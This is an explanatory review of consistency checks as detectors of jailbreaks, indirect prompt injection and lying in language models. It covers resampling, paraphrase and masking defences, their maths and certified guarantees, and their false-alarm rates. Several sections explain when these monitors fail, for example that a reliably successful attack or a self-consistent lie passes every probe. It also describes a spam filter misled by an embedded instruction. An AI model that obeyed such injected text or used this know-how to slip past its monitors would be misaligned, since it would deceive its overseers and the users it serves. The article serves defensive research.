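# Can comparing a language model's answers across queries reveal jailbreaks, injected instructions or lies?

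## What consistency checks compare and what they are meant to catch

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. A consistency check uses this variation by sending the model several related queries, comparing the outputs, and treating a certain pattern of agreement or disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. The method is attractive because it requires neither the correct answer nor access to the model's inner workings. An early version, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), was designed to detect invented facts. Researchers have since tried the idea on two rather different problems, detecting attacks on models and detecting when models lie.

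### Five ways to ask again

If a model answers "France" to the question "Which country is Paris in?", the simplest check is resampling, which means sending exactly the same question another nine times to see whether the answer is still France. A paraphrase check rewords the question ("Paris is a city in what country?") or alters a few characters of it. An entailment probe is a further question whose answer the first answer settles or at least constrains, such as "Is Paris in Europe?" Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, use Paris, France and Europe to show that such implications depend on background knowledge. A model that puts Paris in France but denies that Paris is in Europe may simply be wrong about where France is.

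A looser check asks a follow-up question, which may ask the model how it knows or raise the same fact again in a setting where nothing pushes the model towards a particular answer. The last design removes part of the input. If the user had pasted in a travel article along with the question, one could delete either the article or the question. Without the question, the model has not been asked to name a country, so if "France" still appears, something in the article is producing it.

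| Design | What stays fixed | What changes | What counts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The whole prompt | Only the random draw | Answers that contradict one another |
| Paraphrase check | The meaning of the prompt | Its wording, or a few characters | Answers that diverge; in one version, also refusals of every copy |
| Entailment probe | The facts at issue | The question | An answer that the earlier answer rules out |
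| Follow-up question | The subject | The question, or the pressure on the model | A reply that contradicts the earlier answer, or a pattern of replies typical of lies |
| Re-running with part of the input removed | The rest of the input | The user's request, or the outside material | Without the request: the same action. Without the outside material: a different action |

Every design also needs a rule for deciding when two outputs agree, since a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. The version of SelfCheckGPT in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of made-up content, splits the main answer into sentences and draws K further samples. A second, smaller model then estimates how likely it is that each sample contradicts each sentence. The score is the worst sentence's average:

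score = max over sentences j of (1/K) × Σₖ P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

Suppose four samples contradict one sentence with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, while every other sentence averages below 0.1. The answer scores 0.6 because the rule takes the highest sentence average, so a single invented sentence can give a long, otherwise sound answer a poor score. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists four other ways to score the samples. One generates questions from the first answer and compares the answers that the different samples imply. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, is another.

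Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, a paraphrase check for attacks, use a more roundabout measure. They make four to eight altered copies of a prompt, turn the model's answer to each copy into a vector, and compute the similarity of every pair of answers. Each answer i then has a row of similarities, which they rescale to sum to one and call Qᵢ. The divergence between two answers is

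D(i, j) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

This value is zero when the two rows match and grows when one answer differs from the others. If the value for any pair of rows exceeds a threshold (0.02 for text prompts to GPT-3.5), the check flags the prompt.

Unlike resampling, rewording can change a question's meaning, in which case the answers should differ. Wu and colleagues point out this risk when a language model does the rewording, as it usually does. They instead leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. For example, a remark about tourists at a castle precedes an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

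### Four conditions behind a bad output

A check may have to tell apart four conditions, and they leave different traces.

A model makes an honest error when it gives a false answer and has no better one to give. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that this is often confused with lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept the statement as true. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so they define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model would be lying if it said Paris was in France when asked neutrally but in Belgium when trying to sell a Belgian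 holiday. If it always said Belgium, it would be mistaken rather than lying.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The output need not contain anything false, and a recipe for something dangerous is more harmful if it works.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct kind that the user types in, and notes that the user is often the victim. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that can call tools to do things such as send mail or move money. The output may look innocent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a spam filter built on a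 language model, which labels a scam "Not spam" because the message contains an instruction to the model.

Consistency checks rely on a different assumption for each problem they are meant to catch. For honest errors, the assumption is that when a model lacks the answer it will guess, and its guesses will vary. For jailbreaks, it is that the attack depends on its exact wording, so small changes break it. For injected instructions, it is that the agent's action depends more on the planted text than on the user's request. For lies, it is that the model can still produce the true answer and will do so in response to other questions. Any of these assumptions could fail on its own. The first sometimes does, and Wu and colleagues warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong".

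A resampling check treats conflicting answers as a warning sign, but a test for lying can treat them as a reason not to report a lie. Ren and colleagues ask a model for each fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has "no belief" and do not count its statement as a lie.

### When agreement is the alarm

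Whether agreement between a model's answers is a good sign depends on how the queries differ. When a question is only reworded, the answer should stay the same. Some other changes to the input should change the output, and in those cases agreement is the sign of manipulation.

The clearest example is checking an agent's tool calls. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) re-runs the agent each time it proposes a tool call, after weakening anything in the outside material that could work as a command. The agent should still propose a call that serves the user, because the user's request is still there, whereas a call that came from an injected instruction should disappear or change, which raises the alarm. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the test by masking the user's request and treating any action that still appears as suspicious. *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two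 in four runs, which use the original input, the input with the request masked, the input with the tool content cleaned, and the input with both changes.

A consistency check has to be right about what should change between runs, and that isn't always obvious. He et al. consider a user who asks an agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. The page should determine who gets the message, so deleting it would change a legitimate action. They therefore weaken the commands in outside material and try to keep the information. They also exclude cases where a user tells an agent to carry out everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. That user has handed over control, and comparing runs can't separate the user's wishes from the attacker's.

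Agreement can be a warning sign in a paraphrase check too. If the model refuses all the altered copies of a prompt, the refusals resemble one another and the divergence is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that flags unanimous refusal whatever the divergence. The rule is sensible, but it makes the detector rely partly on the model's existing tendency to refuse. It would also flag harmless requests that an overcautious model refuses.

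### Flagging an attempt, flagging an output, replacing an output

Studies of "detection" have three different goals that are easy to mix up. An operator may want to know that someone is attempting an attack, perhaps to ban the account. The operator may instead want to know that an attack has worked and that this particular output is unsafe. Or the operator may only want a safe answer to show the user, without needing to know whether there was an attack.

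Many attempted attacks fail. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, fewer than half of the injections worked even with no detector in place. The detectors did not single out the ones that worked. For two production systems, 39% to 44% of the attacks they missed would have succeeded, against 37% to 46% of those they caught. A consistency check looks at what the model does, so in principle it is better suited to detecting successful attacks than attempts. It may have nothing to find when an attack fails and the model carries on as normal. Whether an alarm on a failed attack is correct depends on whether the goal is to detect attempts or successes. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, which the study counts as errors. Zhang and colleagues kept only attack prompts that they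 had seen succeed against the target model, so their detection rates cover only successful attacks.

Smoothing defences replace the model's answer. The algorithm in *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) returns an answer, although the paper describes the method as a way to "detect adversarial inputs". It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. A judging function then marks each response as objectionable or not, and the user receives one of the responses in the majority. If three of ten responses are objectionable, the user gets one of the other seven, but if seven are objectionable, the user gets one of those. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) follows the same steps but paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt instead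 of changing its characters at random.

A defence of this kind answers an altered version of every prompt, so it harms innocent users in a way that a count of false alarms would miss. Ji and colleagues measured how often the model Vicuna-13B followed harmless instructions correctly. Its score fell from 46.8% to 18.7% when SmoothLLM swapped characters, and to 44.2% with the best variant of their own defence.

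### Measuring success, and the trouble with rare attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the output or action the attacker wants. It is the natural measure for a replacement defence, but it depends on how success is judged. Some studies count every response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, while Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without some measure of how well the model answers harmless queries.

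A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it flags. This rate depends heavily on which harmless queries are used. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested commercial and open safeguards on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and every dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of them on average. One product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. Its false positive rate on the prompt-injection tests was 14.4%.

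Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUROC grades the score without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it averages over all thresholds, including those that raise too many false alarms to be practical. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compared two injection detectors, and the one that trailed elsewhere led by 0.937 to 0.850 when only false positive rates below 10% counted. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the share of each family of attacks that a detector catches within a strict limit on false alarms.

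The limit has to be strict because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million queries, 1,000 of them attacks, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the other queries. It raises 900 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 900 / 50,850, or under 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

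Measured detectors perform much like the imaginary one. At the same mix of 999 harmless queries to each attack, the two detectors in *PIDS-Bench* have a precision of 7.0% and 3.8%, down from 89.3% and 81.3% when one query in ten is an attack. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 0.4%, or about 250 alarms for each real attack it flags. The *PIDS-Bench* detectors are trained text classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to every kind of detector. Precision can be raised by checking only when attacks make up a larger share of the cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns fraudulent calls, recommends checking only at high-value moments, such as before a large transfer. An operator could likewise check an agent only when it is about to send money or delete something.

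That would also save money. A check that needs n extra queries multiplies the running cost by roughly n + 1, if the queries are of similar length. A defended agent used about twice as many tokens as an undefended one, according to He and colleagues. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 to altered forms of it. With eight extra queries per prompt, the imaginary service would make eight million extra calls to the model, nearly 8,900 for each attack it caught. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the bill. Using fewer samples does lower it, sometimes with little loss in performance. In *SelfCheckGPT*, when ChatGPT judged GPT-3's text, going from 20 samples to four lowered the correlation with human ratings of factuality only from 78.3% to 76.5%.

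## Mathematical results on when manipulation must cause disagreement

The argument for resampling is that manipulation makes a model's answers unstable. Simple probability shows how unstable they have to be. Suppose an attack makes the model give the attacker's answer with probability p on each run, the model otherwise gives one particular other answer, and the runs are independent. Across n runs the model gives the attacker's answer every time with probability pⁿ, and the other answer every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In all remaining cases the operator sees a disagreement, so its probability is

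1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability p of the attacker's answer | Chance of a disagreement in 5 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 299 |

The check works best against an attack that succeeds half the time, and attackers have good reason to make their attacks succeed more often. An attack that succeeds on every run never causes a disagreement, no matter how many runs the operator compares.

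Honest uncertainty also causes disagreement, which makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose nobody has tampered with the prompt, but the question is hard and the model gives its favoured answer only 60% of the time. Five runs then disagree with probability 0.91, more than twice the probability for an attack with p = 0.9. Using disagreement among five runs to distinguish that attack from the hard question would give an AUROC of about 0.25, which is worse than guessing. If the harmless questions were easy and the model answered them the same way 99% of the time, the AUROC would rise to 0.68.

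Real models can give more than two answers. Splitting the remaining probability among several alternatives makes disagreement somewhat more likely, because the alternatives also differ from one another, but the effect is small when p is close to 1. Having more possible answers also makes an alarm harder to interpret, because several may be correct. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a defence for classification tasks that can flag an input when two classifiers label it differently. They point out that this disagreement signals an error only because two correct labels must agree. A language model asked to "Suggest a name for my cat" can give two different answers that are both good.

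### Why a coherent falsehood passes every probe

An entailment probe can catch a false answer even if the model repeats it on every run. In the example of the model that says Paris is in Belgium to sell a Belgian holiday, the operator asks four yes/no questions and applies some background rules. The rules are that Paris cannot be in two countries, that France and Belgium are both in Europe, and that Paris shares a country with Brussels exactly when Paris is in Belgium, since Brussels is in Belgium.

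| | Is Paris in France? | In Belgium? | In Europe? | In the same country as Brussels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Yes | No | Yes | No | Passes |
| Careless lie | No | Yes | Yes | No | Fails |
| Coherent lie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

If the rules are right, a model that breaks one of them has given at least one false answer, though the operator can't tell which. Breaking no rule is much weaker evidence that all the answers are true. Four yes/no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, and the rules exclude 12 of them. Only one of the remaining four is true. The other three are the coherent lie and two sets that put Paris in neither country, one inside Europe and one outside it.

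Asking more questions doesn't solve this. Each question gives a liar another chance to contradict itself, but for any falsehood that is consistent with itself and the rules, there is a full set of consistent answers: the ones that would be true if the falsehood were. To rule out the coherent lie, the operator has to know something independently, such as that Paris and Brussels are in different countries. The operator is then checking an answer against a known fact, not relying on consistency alone. Logic alone can't determine whether models that lie actually keep their answers consistent.

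### SmoothLLM's guarantee

Resampling the same prompt doesn't change the attack's success probability p, whereas a paraphrase check is meant to lower it. Suppose an attack works 99% of the time on the original prompt but only half the time on each of four reworded copies. The chance that all five answers agree is then about 6%, compared with 95% for five runs of the original.

The smoothing defence SmoothLLM comes with a theorem about how much random character changes help against jailbreaks that append a hostile string, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and succeeds whenever fewer have.

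The defence doesn't know where the suffix is, so it makes changes across the whole prompt. Let the prompt have m characters, of which s belong to the suffix. For each copy, the defence picks M positions at random and replaces the character at each with a random one from an alphabet of v characters. A copy stops the attack if at least k positions in the suffix end up with a new character. (A random replacement matches the old character one time in v.) Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance α that a copy stops the attack is

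α = Σᵢ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)] × P(at least k of i replacements are new characters)

where i runs from k up to M or s, whichever is smaller. The part in square brackets is the chance that exactly i of the M positions fall in the suffix. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(s, i) belongs, apparently a slip.)

The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the alphabet had 100 characters. If the defence changes 10% of the prompt, M is 16 and about nine of the changes land in the suffix. That gives α = 0.99 for k = 5 and 0.78 for k = 8. If it changes 5%, M is 8, and α for k = 8 drops to 0.008 because all eight changes must land in the suffix to stop the attack.

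In the vote over N copies a tie counts as a success, so the defence works if at least half of the copies stop the attack. The probability of that is

P(defence succeeds) = Σₜ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), with t running from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the defence succeeds about 99% of the time at α = 0.8, 62% at α = 0.5 and 0.2% at α = 0.1. If α is above one half, enough copies make the defence almost certain to succeed, but if it is below one half, adding copies eventually lowers the success rate. At α = 0.4, ten copies succeed 37% of the time and a hundred copies about 3%. Two copies succeed 64% of the time, because the tie rule then requires only one of them to stop the attack.

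The formal version of the theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires that k be no larger than either M or the length of the suffix. If an attack can survive more changes than the defence makes, α is zero and there is no guarantee. A fluent role-play request is a likely example. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) argue in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the hostile content of such a prompt is the meaning of the whole text, which swapping a few letters does not change. The theorem also assumes a judge that recognises every jailbroken response.

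### A certificate fitted to measured attacks

Real attacks don't fail all at once when the kth character changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered more and more characters in jailbreaks against Llama 2 and Vicuna, in versions with seven billion parameters, and found that the success rate decayed roughly exponentially. They therefore relax the definition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Their lower bound is

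α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the M changes fall in the suffix)

and the formula for the vote stays the same. Setting ε to zero recovers the original assumption about what happens after k changes.

They consider an organisation that wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. For scattered character swaps on Llama 2, the attack success rate after k changes was approximately 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 0.05 at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 changed characters, they conclude that ten copies are typically enough. This is cautious, because their bound puts α at 0.93 or more, so three copies would succeed at least 98.6% of the time.

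The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the fitted curve. The curve levels off at 1.3%, so no number of changes could justify an ε below that. The paper also fits a curve for changes made in one continuous patch, 0.1650e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427. With that curve, keeping ε at 0.05 would require k = 28. The defence changes only 24 characters in the example, so the theorem's condition would fail.

The certificate is better understood as a forecast for known attacks than as a guarantee against new ones. To use it, an operator needs to know how quickly a given attack weakens on a given model and how long the hostile suffix is, and can measure these only on attacks that someone has already collected. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix in response to the altered copies, and they warn that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models.

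### Why a unanimous vote needs six copies

The calculations so far assume a known α. An operator who sees only the votes must instead infer α from them. If every altered copy tested produced a refusal, does it follow that most of the possible copies would too?

Pratap and colleagues answer this with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion from a sample. At the 5% two-sided level, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, a unanimous vote of N copies gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/N) for the true proportion. This limit is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a unanimous vote establishes a majority only with six or more copies. Five are too few because, if refusals and failures were equally likely, all five copies would produce refusals by chance with probability 1/32, or 3.1%, which is above the 2.5% allowed. For six copies the probability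 is 1/64, or 1.6%, which is below it.

A five-copy vote therefore can't certify a majority at this level, even if all five agree. A ten-copy vote can, provided no more than one copy dissents. The minimum number of copies depends on the convention, and an operator who put the whole 5% on one side would need only five.

Certifying a majority is also of limited value, because the attack may have succeeded in most of the altered copies. An attack that survives in 95% of copies will win all six votes 74% of the time. The bound also covers only the prompt the operator tested. Randomized smoothing, the image-recognition method on which SmoothLLM builds, can turn votes into a guarantee for every input within some distance of the one tested, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input.

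### Guarantees that limit how much the attacker writes

Some theorems assume nothing about how fragile an attack is. They limit how much of the prompt the attacker can change. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, show the model a random selection of the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeat this many times. Suppose the attacker has replaced r of T tokens and the model sees u of them. The chance that it sees none of the replacements is

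ρ = C(T − r, u) / C(T, u)

In those draws the attacked prompt looks exactly like the original, so the attacker can lower the refusal rate by at most 1 − ρ. If the model refuses the original in more than 1/2 + (1 − ρ) of draws, it must still refuse the attacked version in most draws.

This guarantee is strong but hard to obtain. With 100 tokens, ten of them visible and three replaced, ρ is 0.73, and the model has to refuse the original in more than 77% of draws while seeing only a tenth of the text each time. With 50 tokens visible and just one replaced, it would have to refuse in more than 100% of draws, which is impossible. The method can therefore only certify a model that recognises a harmful request from less than half of its tokens. Cheng and colleagues train their model to cope with missing text. However, they state the theorem with a smaller margin than their proof requires, so their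 reported guarantees are too strong.

Erase-and-Check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, deletes tokens in a systematic order instead. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d. A safety filter examines the full prompt and every shortened version, and the procedure flags the prompt if the filter objects to any of them. For harmful prompts P and any hostile suffix S of at most d tokens, the theorem is

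average detection rate of Erase-and-Check on P + S ≥ average detection rate of the filter on P

The proof takes one step. If the attacker added a seven-token suffix, deleting the last seven tokens recovers the original request, and the filter gives it the same verdict as it would have without the attack. So if the filter would flag the original request but labels the full prompt safe because of the suffix, the manipulation must cause a disagreement between the two verdicts.

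The guarantee can't be better than the filter. When Llama 2 served as the filter, it recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certified detection rate was also 92%. The theorem guarantees detection of any request that the filter catches on its own, but it doesn't cover the other 8%. It also doesn't limit false alarms, and checking more versions of a harmless prompt gives the filter more chances to flag it by mistake. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method using Llama 2 still passed 97% of the harmless prompts tested.

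The other condition is that the hostile text sits at the end of the prompt and is at most d tokens long. Kumar and colleagues extend the theorem to a block inserted anywhere and to tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, a suffix requires checking 20 shortened versions, an inserted block about 2,000, and scattered tokens more than 10²⁰. Even with a small, fast filter, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. If the attacker has rewritten the whole request as a story, there may be no block that can be removed to recover the original request.

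### Detecting an attack and answering correctly

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for classifiers, detecting an attack and answering correctly under attack are closely related problems, even though a detector only has to raise an alarm. If a detector labels an original input correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered input within distance ε, then one can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered input within ε/2.

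Given an altered input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the label the detector gives that input. At least one exists, because the original input is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct.

The converse matters more here because its detector is a consistency check. It starts from a classifier that correctly labels every input within ε/2 of the original input. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. An attacker at distance ε could get a wrong label past this check only if every input within ε/2 of the attacker's input had that same wrong label. But the point halfway between the attacker's input and the original is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly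 and the detector rejects the attacker's input because the two labels differ.

So manipulation must cause disagreement if the classifier already withstands attacks half as large and the check searches every neighbour. Both conditions are hard to meet. The search usually takes far too much computation, and a handful of paraphrases is only a sample of the neighbours. Tramèr used the theorem to test the plausibility of results from 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, though very slow. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy under attack, when the best classifier reached 30%. He attributes most of these results to weak testing, since the vast majority of the detectors had not been tested against attacks designed to evade them.

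These results carry over to text only partly. The proofs require a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The number of changed characters is such a measure, so the argument for converting a detector into a classifier also applies to text when the attacker can substitute only a limited number of characters. It doesn't extend to an attacker who may write anything. Gluch and colleagues note that Tramèr's argument does not cover their setting, where inputs are arbitrary and both sides have limited computing power. Counting two texts as close when they mean roughly the same thing doesn't work either, because a series of small rewordings can add up to a large change in meaning.

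The link between manipulation and disagreement can also fail when a question has many valid answers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some tasks with many valid outputs, detecting a hostile input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the output. This suggests that replacing the answer could sometimes work where detecting the attack could not. Gluch and colleagues also construct a task on which a defender who computes after seeing the input beats every defender who publishes a fixed model with the same training budget. This result is encouraging for defences that use more computation on each query, but the defender in the proof does a separate calculation rather than asking the same model again.

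*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows under cryptographic assumptions that some models have harmful prompts which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. This theorem does not rule out a consistency check that runs the full model several times, because such a check is not faster than the model. Another theorem in the paper is closer to the paraphrase check. If a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, some model has harmful prompts that still work after a filter applies those edits. The models in these proofs are contrived, and the theorems establish only that no filter of the relevant kind can protect every possible model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves a similar limit for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. With limited computing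 power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible when the class of models is rich enough for an attacker to conceal how a model works.

To tell whether the positive theorems apply to a real attack, an operator would have to measure how often the attack succeeds on identical and altered prompts, and check whether its hostile text forms a block short enough to remove. Pratap and colleagues tested such conditions against fluent jailbreaks in their 2026 audit. The operator would also need to measure how often answers disagree on ordinary hard questions, because none of the certificates includes that rate.

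## Tests on honest mistakes

Most of the evidence that disagreement between answers signals a problem comes from models that nobody was attacking. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, sample several replies to each, and check whether the wrong answers vary more than the right ones, which they usually do. Such tests can show that an uncertain model often disagrees with itself, and they give some idea of how many false alarms a check for attacks would raise on ordinary queries. They can't show how a manipulated model behaves, because a jailbreak or an injected instruction may not make the model uncertain about what to write.

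### From counting votes to semantic entropy

Comparing a model's answers began as a way to get better ones. In self-consistency, a method Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a model works through a problem several times, and the most common final answer is chosen. The share of attempts that produce this answer is also a rough measure of confidence. An answer reached in nine attempts out of ten is usually more likely to be correct than one reached in four.

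Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters, but harder to count when they are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing and share hardly any words. SelfCheckGPT (2023) handles free text by looking for contradictions between samples. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar published the same year, groups answers by meaning before counting them.

Suppose an operator asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. A second, smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" pass this test. The entailment has to run both ways because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "Sydney" implies "a city in New South Wales", but a city in New South Wales could also be Newcastle, so those two answers go into different groups. If p is the share of the answers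 that fall into a group, the score is

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the groups.

| Group | Answers | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

With natural logarithms, ten answers score 0 if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean different things, so 0.90 indicates moderate uncertainty. The score doesn't indicate which group of answers is right. It would still be 0.90 if six answers had been Sydney and three Canberra, and it would be 0 if all ten had been Sydney.

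The method works well on wrong answers that vary between samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using one set of trivia questions and one of science questions. Semantic entropy separated these varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92.

### Contradictory forecasts

Semantic entropy compares answers to a single question, while an entailment probe can find contradictions between answers to different questions, even when nobody knows the correct answer to any of them. For instance, to be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The example comes from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which tested forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo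 and GPT-4 against four rules. It scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

| Check | What has to hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded versions of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
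| Monotonicity | Some quantities move only one way, so the 100-metre world record can't get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. The Bayes' rule scores are hard to compare with the others because their scale takes the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation. Suppose a model puts P(B) at 0.5 and P(A given B) at 0.4, so the left side is 0.20. If it puts P(A) at 0.3 and P(B given A) at 0.5, the right side is 0.15. The gap of 0.05 would count as trivial on the negation check, but here its square root is 0.22, which counts as a strong violation.

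Resampling would have missed most of these contradictions. When Fluri and colleagues asked the models the same question four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found by paraphrasing. The models' forecasts were fairly steady for any one wording but changed when the wording changed.

Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Its Bayes violations also rose, from 58.8% to 68.6%, but that is a difference of only five of the 51 sets of questions and could be chance.

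More capable models give contradictory answers less often, but they still give them. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is ruled out, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the engine's assessment of who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its assessment changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. A search algorithm designed to find these failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a defendant but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been worse.

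Newer models can be almost perfectly stable when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models with human survey respondents. People gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about values roughly 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. These figures may not carry over to facts or forecasts, because the questions are about opinions, on which a model may simply have a stock position. A model can also give stable answers that contradict each other. Scout repeated its answers to identically worded items more reliably than people did, but it agreed more often than they did with pairs of opposing statements about personality.

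### Adding a neutral sentence

Finding contradictions helps someone judge whether a model is trustworthy in general, but an operator deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs to know whether instability identifies wrong answers. Wu and colleagues tested this on 16 models and six benchmarks, using the method that puts a neutral sentence before an unchanged question.

They call the method Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. It compares 30 answers to the plain question with 30 answers given after neutral remarks:

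C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the plain question produces answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, while the altered versions produce each answer half the time. If the distance is the share of answers that shifted from A to B, it is 0.4 and C3 is 0.6. The researchers use a more elaborate distance that also works for essays and computer code, but a simpler one gave similar results.

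The table gives the average AUROC across the 16 models for telling right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns give the scores for resampling and a paraphrase check on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | C3 | Resampling | Paraphrase check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (facts in long answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
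| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
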